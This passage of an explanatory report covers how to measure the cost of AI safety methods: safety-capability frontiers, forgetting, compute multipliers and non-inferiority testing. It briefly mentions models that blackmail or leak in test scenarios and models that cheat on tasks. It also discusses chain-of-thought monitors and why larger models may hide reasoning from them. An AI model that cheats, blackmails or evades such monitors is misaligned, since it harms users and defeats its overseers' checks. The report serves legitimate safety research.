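Later results are mixed. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and found that a combined score for knowledge and science correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary agent tasks, 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer models, the two safety correlations moved to 0.34 and −0.16. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, more capable models were generally safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*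 (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, reports that on several of them more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave.

Small samples explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random sets of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

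### Forgetting at equal performance

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used the same kind of comparison to study forgetting, with a new skill in place of safety. They used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) to teach a three-billion-parameter model mathematics, chemistry or software tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, tested each on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks, and drew a frontier for each method. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with RL kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while those trained with SFT lost a substantial part of them.

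The listed sweep settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL, so tuning does not explain RL's lead. Compute was not matched either. In RL, the model wrote 64 answers to each question, while SFT used one ready-made answer.

The source of those answers matters more. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, whereas RL trained the model on its own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two factors by training the model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones. The model forgot roughly as little as it did with full RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL. These results agree with the experiment by Fraser and colleagues, in which models trained on their own answers lost much less safety.

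Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task. They weighted it by the starting model's probabilities, the reverse of the formula given earlier. For the earlier example with two possible answers, this version gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the parameters had changed explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%. When they calculated which correct labels would move the small image model least and used those labels for SFT, the model forgot even less than it did with RL.

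Later studies mostly support the result but complicate the explanation. *GFT* (2026) also found that SFT produced the largest KL and the most forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that SFT on answers from a large Qwen model caused much wider forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, so forgetting depends on how well the teacher suits the student. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) reported in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that RL preserved more ability despite a larger KL. This is a weak counterexample because they measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one and started RL from a model already trained with SFT.

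None of these studies trained models to be safe. If the pattern holds for safety training, a method that keeps KL low should have a smaller tax at a given level of safety. KL can't replace the safety measurement, though, because two methods with the same KL could make a model safer by different amounts.

### A geometric theory of the tax

Some researchers hope to predict the frontier before any safety training. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) assumes that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Moving the activations along one direction makes the model safer, and moving them along others improves particular capabilities. If the safety direction overlaps with the capability directions, changing safety will also change capability.

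Let v be the safety direction, with length 1, and let C be the space spanned by the capability directions. The tax rate is the squared length of the part of v that lies inside C:

τ = ‖P_C v‖²

P_C v is the projection of v onto C. The rate τ runs from 0, where safety and capability are independent, to 1, where safety lies entirely within the capability space. Training can shift the activations by at most B, which stands for the limit set by the KL penalty. The largest safety gain that leaves capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ).

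With a single capability at an angle α to the safety direction, τ is cos²α and the frontier is

safety gain = ΔC × cos α + sin α × √(B² − ΔC²)

where ΔC is the change in capability. The table works this out for B = 1.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Largest possible safety gain | Capability change at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1 | +0.5 |
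| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 |

At 120°, safety can rise by 0.87 with no loss of capability, but the last 0.13 lowers capability by half a unit, so a test at one mild setting can miss the tax. The table also shows a weakness in the tax rate, which is the same at 60° and 120° even though capability rises with safety at 60° and falls at 120°. Young writes that any safety gain requires a loss of capability when τ is 1, but by the formula this is true only if the two directions are opposed. Squaring the overlap removes its sign, so anyone using the theory to predict a tax should also keep the unsquared value, cos α.

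Young also divides the tax rate into a part that comes from the structure of the data and a part that comes from packing many concepts into a model's limited space. The second part should shrink as models get wider, provided the number of relevant capabilities grows more slowly than the width. Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to fade this way, but expects the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry to remain, because the same skills serve both harmless and harmful ends.

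The theory assumes that concepts are straight directions and that training makes only small changes. It describes average behaviour, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks, for which Young thinks the tax is probably higher. It also takes the safety direction as given, although choosing the right one may be the harder problem.

Several earlier findings fit the theory, including that safety training reduces reasoning more than other skills. Young presents them "not as evidence", because they would fit any theory in which the trade-off can range from total to absent. A test of the theory would measure the overlap for each task before safety training, rank the tasks by predicted loss, and compare that ranking with the actual losses afterwards.

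## Expressing the tax as extra compute

A safety-capability frontier gives the performance tax in the units of the capability test, usually benchmark points. Points are hard to compare between tests or convert into money. Researchers can instead report the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the treated model needs to perform as well as the control. A multiplier of 1.14 means that the treated model needs 14% more compute to match the control.

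### Why benchmark points are a poor unit

A one-point difference in score means more on some tests than on others. DeepMind trained two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with about the same number of FLOPs. Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion and about four times as much training text, which was a much better use of the compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports scores for both.

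| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 79.2 | 80.8 | 1.6 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5 | 77.4 | 2.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.0 | 67.6 | 7.6 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6 | 82.3 | 10.7 |

Suppose a safety method had made a model as inefficient as Gopher, and Chinchilla was the control. The tax would be zero on PIQA and nearly 11 points on RACE-h, so the average tax would depend mostly on which tests the researchers picked.

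Weak models cause another problem, because a model that is already guessing can't score much lower. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found that their smaller models did so badly on standard benchmarks, even without filtering, that the scores could not show whether the filter worked. They compared those models by validation loss instead.

Validation loss falls smoothly as compute rises, so it can be used to measure the tax on small models too. But few people know whether an increase of 0.0062 nats is a lot, and the answer depends on how good the model already is. Converting the increase into the extra compute needed to offset it solves both problems.

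### Deriving the compute multiplier

When developers train a family of models with more and more compute, the loss usually follows a curve called a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, A sets the height of the curve, and b sets how quickly the loss falls. E is the floor, the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the floor as a theoretical lower bound that no model can reach. The part of the loss above the floor is the reducible loss, a term that *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses with the same formula.

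Suppose that at equal compute the treated model's reducible loss is r times the control's. Its curve is then E + r × A × C^(−b). To match a control trained with compute C, the treated model needs a larger amount C′, such that

r × A × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−b)

The A cancels, which leaves (C′/C)^b = r, and therefore

compute multiplier = C′/C = r^(1/b)

The Chinchilla experiments supply realistic values. Their fitted law has separate terms for parameters (P) and training tokens (D):

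L = E + A₁/P^α + A₂/D^β

If a developer splits each compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent b = αβ/(α + β). The fitted values are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which gives b = 0.154. The irreducible loss is 1.69 nats.

For example, a control with a loss of 2.00 is 0.31 nats above the floor. If the treated model has a loss of 2.0062, the gap of 0.0062 is 2% of that distance, so r is 1.02 and the multiplier is 1.02^(1/0.154), or about 1.14. A 0.3% difference in total loss therefore corresponds to about 14% more compute. The increase is this large because, with this exponent, doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss.

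The extra 14% of training compute also increases the compute needed to use the model. The Chinchilla experiments showed that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in about equal proportion. An extra 14% of compute would therefore go into about 7% more parameters and 7% more training tokens, and every answer from the larger model would take about 7% more compute.

### How the choice of curve changes the answer

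An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), used power laws with no floor, and its exponent for compute was about 0.05. On that curve the whole loss is reducible, so r is 2.0062/2.00, or 1.0031. The multiplier is 1.0031^20, or about 1.06. The tax for the same models and the same gap is therefore 6% instead of 14%.

The two curves differ in how much a little extra compute lowers the loss. At a loss of 2.00, 1% more compute lowers it by 0.154 × 0.31 × 1%, or 0.00048 nats, on the curve with a floor, and by 0.05 × 2.00 × 1%, or 0.001 nats, on the curve without one. For a small gap, this slope almost entirely determines the tax. On the curve with a floor, dividing the gap of 0.0062 nats by 0.00048 gives a tax of about 13%, close to the exact 14%. If both curves had fitted the same models well at that point, they would have had nearly the same slope there and given nearly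 the same tax. It is therefore safest to measure the slope on the control's own family, for instance by training the control with half, the same and twice the compute.

Borrowing a floor from one study and an exponent from another is worse, because the two values depend on each other. A fit that allows for a floor needs a larger exponent to follow the same data. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) fitted a curve with a floor and got an exponent of about 0.1, twice that of the 2020 study. The Chinchilla floor with an exponent of 0.05 would give a tax of 49%, and the Chinchilla exponent with no floor would give 2%. The Chinchilla floor of 1.69 also depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens, so it doesn't apply to every model.

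Curves that agree within the range of the data can diverge quickly beyond it. At 29 times the compute, the curve without a floor reaches a loss of 1.69, which the other curve never reaches. Even the Chinchilla researchers, who fitted their own experiments in three ways, could only place the best model size for Gopher's budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies* checked its curve by training one larger model. Someone measuring an alignment tax could run a similar check by fitting the curves without the largest treated model and control, then comparing the predicted losses for those two models with the measured ones.

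Random variation between runs can also look like a tax. If two runs of the same model differ by 0.003 nats because of their random seeds, the apparent tax is about 6%. *Scaling Collapse* estimated its expected losses from five seeds.

### Whether the tax grows with the model

The multiplier r^(1/b) is the same at every scale if r stays constant, but the tax could instead be a fixed number of nats. The table compares these two cases, using the Chinchilla values and a gap that starts at 0.0062 nats.

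| Control's compute | Control's loss | Tax if the gap stays at 2% of reducible loss | Tax if the gap stays at 0.0062 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.000 | 14% | 14% |
| 10× | 1.907 | 14% | 21% |
| 100× | 1.843 | 14% | 31% |
| 1,000× | 1.797 | 14% | 47% |

If the gap in nats stays constant as models grow, the tax in compute keeps rising, because each further nat takes more compute to gain. An experiment at one size can't show whether the gap in nats or the tax in compute stays constant, so the scaling fits for Steerling-8B, with and without its concept layer, are more informative than a single pair of models.

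If the gap in loss between the treated model and the control never shrinks as compute grows, the treated model has a higher loss floor. Once the control's loss falls below that floor, no amount of compute will let the treated model match it, and the compute multiplier is infinite. This could well happen when an intervention changes the architecture. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* found a higher floor for diffusion models, which fill in missing text over several passes, than for models that predict one token at a time.

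Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by estimating how little compute the control would need to match the treated model. In the example, it would need 1/1.14, or 88%, of the compute it used. Researchers need to train a few smaller controls, which takes little compute, but they don't have to guess how the treated model would improve with more training.

### Extra compute when the model is in use

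A developer can also make up for lost performance by giving the aligned model more compute for each question. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines a T% tax as needing T% more inference compute to recover the original performance. Leike illustrates this with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the system keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

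Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. He calculates the tax as 4 × 10%, or 40%, but as a reader pointed out, it should be 30%. The model writes one answer to 90% of tasks and four to the rest, an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers. In general,

inference tax = f × (n − 1)

where f is the share of tasks that need n answers. Leike's version counts the answer that the model would have written anyway as an extra one.

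The formula leaves out the compute needed to choose the best answer. If a reward model as large as the language model processes every candidate, each candidate takes about twice the compute, and the 30% becomes 70%. Long prompts lower the percentage, because the model needs to process the prompt only once. With a 3,000-token prompt and 500-token answers, a second answer raises the total from 3,500 tokens to 4,000, an increase of 14%.

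Extra attempts don't always help. Suppose the control solves 70% of a set of maths problems and the treated model solves 60%, and a program can check the answers. If every new attempt at a failed problem has a 60% chance of success, the treated model has to retry one-sixth of all the problems to recover the missing 10 points, which is a tax of 17%. But if safety training removed a skill that those problems require, every retry will fail, however much inference compute is used. Researchers should therefore test the treated model with several attempts before they convert a drop in points into a percentage of compute.

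Some safety measures use inference compute directly, so their tax needs no conversion. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company's new monitoring system adds this overhead to the work it covers.

### An autoencoder inside GPT-4

An early example of expressing a performance loss in terms of compute comes from interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activations using a few features from a very long list. People can recognise what many of the features stand for. Researchers measure how much the autoencoder misses by replacing the original activations with its reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model's predictions become.

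*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) expresses the damage from an autoencoder as lost compute. The autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on one layer of GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Yet the same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the measure used in earlier studies, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing them ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

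The earlier worked example shows how both figures can be right. If the original model has a loss of 2.00, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has 10^0.154, or 1.43, times the reducible loss, for a total loss of 2.13. If zeroing the activations raises the loss to 9.33, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.13 avoids 98.2% of that increase. The remaining 1.8% equals the increase in loss from training with 90% less compute.

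Ten times more training would not necessarily make up for the performance lost to the autoencoder. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to achieve the same reconstruction error, so with a fixed autoencoder the gap would probably widen as the model grew. GPT-4's users didn't experience this loss, because researchers can study a model through an autoencoder without changing it. The loss would be a performance tax only if a developer released the model with the reconstruction in place. Designs that build readability into the released model do impose a tax on users, and weight-sparse models, which have most of their connections removed, can require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

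### Removing knowledge from a model

A compute multiplier can also measure a safety method's benefit, so it is easy to misread. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping related subjects such as biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. Their filter labels individual tokens as medical. The most thorough version replaces those tokens with a placeholder and doesn't train the model to predict them. For their largest model (1.8 billion parameters), they report a "7000× compute slowdown" on medical text, meaning that an unfiltered model would need only 1/7000 of the compute to predict that text equally well. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30×.

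The aim was to make the model bad at medicine, so the multiplier of 7,000 measures the benefit. The tax is the multiplier on everything else, which the paper doesn't give. Based on a single training run, it reports no noticeable drop on multiple-choice questions in other subjects, apart from a slight one in biology, and very slight losses on general instructions. It also measures every model's loss on biology papers and other non-medical papers, so applying the calculation that produced the 7,000 figure to those losses would give the tax.

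The figure of 7,000 is uncertain. The paper describes models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the usual 20 or so training tokens per parameter, the largest took roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A factor of 7,000 is well outside that range, so it probably depends on extending the unfiltered models' curve to lower compute. The paper treats that curve as a power law with no floor. If there is a floor, the real curve is steeper at low compute, and the slowdown is smaller than 7,000. The slowdown would still be very large, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

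The filter uses two 224-million-parameter models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards. At an estimated 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, labelling the training text takes about 8% as much compute as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model on it. For a model the size of Chinchilla, it would be about 0.2%, so the overhead matters much less at the scale where companies would use the filter.

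*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a tax in compute. Its method reserves a few of the model's neurons and attention heads for an unwanted subject. Text that a classifier confidently assigns to that subject changes only the reserved parts, which the developers set to zero after training. When the researchers used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, it slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by 6%.

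In return, the model had less biology knowledge at any given level of general knowledge than models trained on filtered data. Its advantage over filtering was smaller when Shilov and colleagues tried to teach the biology back. Their model took 92 million tokens of biology text to recover, the same as a model trained with a strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million for a weaker one. A model treated with RMU after training took only 13 million. A developer who worries mainly about retraining might therefore prefer the filter, depending on how much general knowledge it removes.

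### Paying for readable reasoning

Another model can monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought, or written working, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls a model monitorable if a monitor can predict things like whether the model cheated on a task. Larger models do more computation for each token they write, so more of their reasoning can happen inside the network, which the monitor doesn't read.

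OpenAI pretrained a family of models across a hundredfold range of compute, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared their monitorability at equal capability. In general, a smaller model at high reasoning effort could perform about as well as a larger one at low effort, and the smaller model's reasoning was easier to monitor.

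This readability requires extra inference compute. Suppose a 40-billion-parameter model solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter model needs 12,000. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, the larger model uses 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and the smaller one 2.4 × 10¹⁴, so the tax is 50%. The smaller model may also take longer to answer, which OpenAI did not account for.

OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both this extra compute and a loss of capability. A developer could instead use the extra compute to let the larger model think for longer. The larger model would then do slightly better than the smaller one, and that difference is the tax at equal compute. The two figures describe the same choice in different units, so anyone who quotes a monitorability tax should say whether capability or compute was held equal.

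The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests also covered only the kinds of task used in training, and a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. The tax on readable reasoning may well grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models with lower loss are better at reasoning without writing it down, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. If so, a developer who wants readable reasoning will have to choose a model further below the best one available, and either use more compute for reasoning or accept a larger loss of capability.

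## Deciding whether "no cost" has been shown

A measured tax close to zero, in points or in compute, can mean either that a safety method has no cost or that the test was too small to detect one. Papers sometimes report "no significant difference" between the models without addressing this ambiguity.

Suppose a control answers 140 of 200 questions correctly (70%) and the treated model answers 134 (67%). The control alone is right on 13 questions, and the treated model alone is right on 7. The measured tax is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from −1.4 to 7.4 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes a loss of 7 points, which many users would notice. By testing on fewer questions, a developer could make a real loss less likely to show up as statistically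 significant.

Significance is also a poor guide to the size of a difference. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) compared low-compute methods of classifying items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, with the best published results from methods based on large language models. On one dataset, a low-compute method scored 8 points lower, but the gap was not significant because scores varied so much between runs. On another dataset, a gap of 1.5 points was significant.

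### Non-inferiority and equivalence

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a gentler or cheaper treatment works as well as the usual one. Before the trial they fix a non-inferiority margin, m, which is the largest loss that will still count as "no worse". They then assume that the loss is at least m and look for evidence against that assumption. For a performance tax T, the treated model passes if

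estimated T + 1.645 × SE < m

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. With the factor 1.645, a model whose true loss is exactly m has at most a 5% chance of passing. In the example above, SE is 2.2 points, so the left side is 6.7, and the test rules out only losses larger than 6.7 points.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes the CAP-IT trial, which used this approach to study lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The measured difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The interval was within the 8-point margin, so the researchers could conclude non-inferiority.

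An equivalence test also rules out a gain of m or more, usually with two one-sided tests (TOST), one for each direction. The test a developer needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | Where the interval for T must lie |
|---|---|
| The tax is negative | Entirely below 0 |
| There is no cost | Entirely below m |
| Capability is unchanged | Entirely between −m and m |

A small but real loss can pass the second and third tests. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. All were 4.8 points or less, within its equivalence margin of 10. A developer who finds such a loss should report "a loss of less than m", along with the estimate.

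### Choosing the margin

The margin should reflect how large a loss would be noticeable to users or in a budget. Suppose a support service answers 100,000 questions a month and each wrong answer takes $4 of staff time to fix. A loss of one point means 1,000 more wrong answers, or $4,000 a month. If the company wouldn't mind spending another $8,000 a month, its margin is 2 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also uses 2 points, but recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

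The margin can also come from a compute budget. If a developer could easily spare 5% more training compute, the Chinchilla curve gives a margin of about 0.0024 nats at a loss of 2.00. A margin based on a budget or service agreement is easier to defend than a round number, according to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after the trial. It also warns against choosing a margin only because a trial of affordable size could meet it. If no affordable trial can rule out a loss that matters, the researchers should say so.

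The agency also doesn't let researchers use a treatment's expected advantages, such as lower toxicity, to justify planning a wider margin. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't call a 4-point loss "no cost" just because the model is safer. The loss is still an alignment tax, though it may well be worth accepting.

Researchers who didn't set a margin beforehand can still report how large a loss their data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds and does not treat them as proof of equivalence.

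Medicine has a reporting checklist for non-inferiority trials, the CONSORT extension. According to *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, it asks for the margin, the method of choosing it, the sample-size calculation, and whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided. Even in medicine, compliance is inconsistent. Schiller, Burchardi and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials*, reviewed 209 reports and found that half did not give the method of randomisation.

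AI developers often leave out the margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which uses less memory, was as good as the original. None stated a margin set in advance, and none came with the question-by-question results a reader would need to check the claim.

A margin is also useless if the test can't detect a loss. The European Medicines Agency warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the risk of wrongly concluding that one is no worse than the other. The best check in medicine is a third group that receives a placebo. AI researchers could add a third model known to be slightly worse, such as a version of the control trained on less text. If the benchmark can't distinguish that model from the control, a pass for the treated model means little. PIQA, on which Gopher and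 Chinchilla had identical scores, would probably fail this check.

### How many questions a test needs

Both models should answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between the two models' scores on each question, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models and subtracting the scores cancels out that shared difficulty.

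For each question, the difference is +1 if only the control is right, −1 if only the treated model is right, and 0 otherwise. T is the average difference over n questions, and q is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. If the true tax is zero, each difference has variance q, so the standard error of T is √(q/n).

To pass, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors below m. If m were exactly 1.645 standard errors above zero, a method with no cost would pass only half the time, since chance puts half of all estimates above the true value. Moving m another 0.84 standard errors away raises the chance of passing, called the power of the test, to 80%:

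m = (1.645 + 0.84) × √(q/n)

Solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × q / m²

With q at 10%, the test needs about 6,200 questions for a margin of 1 point and about 1,500 for a margin of 2 points. If the models answered different questions, the variance would be 2p(1 − p) instead of q, where p is their accuracy. For models that are right half the time, that variance is five times as large, so a 1-point margin would need about 31,000 questions per model.

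The table turns the formula round to give the smallest margin that some common tests can support, with q again at 10%.

| Test | Questions | Smallest margin at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 14.3 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 6.1 points |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 1,319 | 2.2 points |
| MATH (harder maths) | 5,000 | 1.1 points |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 12,032 | 0.7 points |

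The first two rows are rough estimates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual error-bar formulas are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. On AIME, the models would disagree on only about three problems.

The value of q matters as much as the number of questions. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) consider 10% typical of compressed models. They also found that rerunning an unchanged model, sometimes with different software or hardware, changed whether 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers were right. In Singh's collection of compressed models, the median q was 14% on MMLU but 4.8% on GPQA, a harder science test. A 2-point margin would therefore require 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA. Safety training may change more answers than compression does, so it is best to measure q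 in a small pilot first.

Several things can push n higher:

- **A real but acceptable loss.** If the true tax is half a point and the margin is 1 point, the test has only half a point to spare, and n rises fourfold to about 24,700.
- **A claim of equivalence.** Passing in both directions with 80% power takes 1.28 instead of 0.84, or about 8,600 questions. Singh uses 0.84 for equivalence tests, which gives a power of only about 60%.
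- **A stricter standard of evidence.** The European Medicines Agency allows a 2.5% chance of a false pass instead of 5%. This replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and takes about 7,800 questions.
- **Related questions.** The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a multilingual maths test, are translations of 250 problems. Miller found that allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error of a model's score, so the 2,500 questions were worth only about 700 independent ones.

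### Questions, answers and training runs

The calculation so far is about two particular models that each answer every question once. A claim about a safety method has to allow for three kinds of chance: which questions are in the test, which answers the models happen to sample, and how each training run happened to turn out. For the difference between a method and its control, roughly,

SE² = ω²/n + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/(n × K × R) + 2τ²/R

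ω² is the variance between questions in the true difference between the models, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances in each model's answers to the same question. K is the number of answers per question, R is the number of training runs on each side, and τ is the standard deviation of the overall score between training runs. The first two terms come from Miller's formula for a single pair of models, and the third adds the variation between training runs.

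Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would cut it only to about 6.6, because the variation between questions would remain. Setting the temperature to zero makes each model's answers more consistent, but it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions, which triples in another of Miller's examples.

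Consistent scores across repeated runs can also give false confidence. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process images and video, ran one model three times and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on five tasks. It warns that this small spread can't show whether two models differ, because all three runs used the same questions.

Only more training runs reduce the third term. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to improve their accuracy with new training sets. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was wider than any difference they had been trying to explain. The usual error bar for their 1,000 questions was ±3.4 points.

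Pretraining loss also varies between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and found a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats. The worked example in the previous section converted a smaller gap, 0.0062 nats, into a 14% tax. Loss may vary less between seeds in larger training runs.

Researchers can't estimate τ from one run on each side. If they knew it was 1 point, the difference between the two runs would still have a standard error of 1.4 points, even with unlimited questions, so the upper limit on the tax would be 2.3 points above the estimate. Showing that the tax is below 1 point would take about 13 runs per side, by the same reasoning as the formula for n. Even a 2-point margin would take about 60 runs per side with the Greek models' standard deviation of 4.4 points.

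One run can still support a claim about one model. A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release is worse than the model it started from can compare the two directly, since both already exist. But another developer can't tell from the result what to expect from using the same method.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tested for equivalence using eight training runs, each with a different random seed. Each run used DPO to fine-tune a four-billion-parameter model on preference pairs about company filings, with no safety content. Yuan set a margin of 5 points in advance, though after seeing pilot results for two of the seeds, and tested three tasks with 160 questions each. A task passed only if its 90% intervals across training runs and across questions were both within the margin, and at least seven of the eight runs were individually within it.

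| Task | Score before | Tax | Interval across runs | Interval across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.5 | 0.6 | −1.0 to 2.1 | −0.9 to 1.8 |
| Writing a call to a software tool | 98.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 to 4.6 | 2.0 to 5.3 |
| Sorting a request into one of five categories | 93.8 | 30.2 | 24.7 to 35.7 | 25.5 to 34.9 |

Extraction passed, but tool calls narrowly failed because one interval reached 5.3 points, over the 5-point margin. Both intervals exclude zero, so the loss is probably real. The margin was also generous for tool calls, since the error rate could have risen from 1.25% to 6.25% without failing. The control was the starting model, so the study doesn't show how much of the loss neutral fine-tuning would have caused.

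### Several benchmarks at once

The average tax can be small even when the loss on one task is large. If Yuan's sorting task had been one of ten and the other nine had lost nothing, the average tax would have been 3 points, well within the margin, but the model would still have been close to useless for a company that used it to sort requests.

Kübler and colleagues propose looking for losses with three tests together. One pools the questions from all benchmarks, one looks for the largest drop on any single benchmark after allowing for chance, and one combines the evidence from the separate benchmarks. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, the pooled loss was only 0.11 points, and chance alone would produce a loss at least that large 21% of the time. In the largest-drop test, the corresponding probability was 1.4%. Because the researchers tested 13 altered models, this is weak evidence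 of a loss, but the pooled result alone would not have suggested one.

Podstawski's comparison covered 24 tasks from three studies and gave each low-compute method the same budget of 50 tuning attempts. Correct & Smooth, which uses word frequencies and the links between items, had the smallest median gap, at 2.3 points behind the best published result. It was within 3 points or ahead on 15 tasks, but 10.9 points behind on one task and 3.5 ahead on another. The published result was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks that Podstawski could test, and significantly worse on one.

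On the other nine, Podstawski avoids calling the methods equivalent. In one setting on Cora, a network of scientific papers, the published method scored 88.2 and Correct & Smooth scored 86.5, with four runs each. The gap is 1.7 points, but given the variation between runs, its upper limit is about 4.7 points, so Correct & Smooth would fail a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin.

A claim of no cost on every benchmark in a fixed list requires every benchmark to pass. Yuan used this rule, which needs no further correction for the number of tests but does need more data. If each of ten independent benchmarks has an 80% chance of passing, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. With a 1-point margin and a q of 10%, raising the chance that all ten pass to 80% would take about 13,400 questions per benchmark instead of 6,200.

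If a developer instead names whichever benchmarks passed, some may have passed by luck. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the tests' p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value is the chance of getting evidence at least as strong as the test found if the true loss were as large as the margin. With k tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/k, the next below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one fails. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of when search agents need to verify their results, used Holm's method on five non-inferiority and equivalence tests with a 2-point margin, and all five passed. One dataset was too small for a conclusive test at a stricter 1-point margin.

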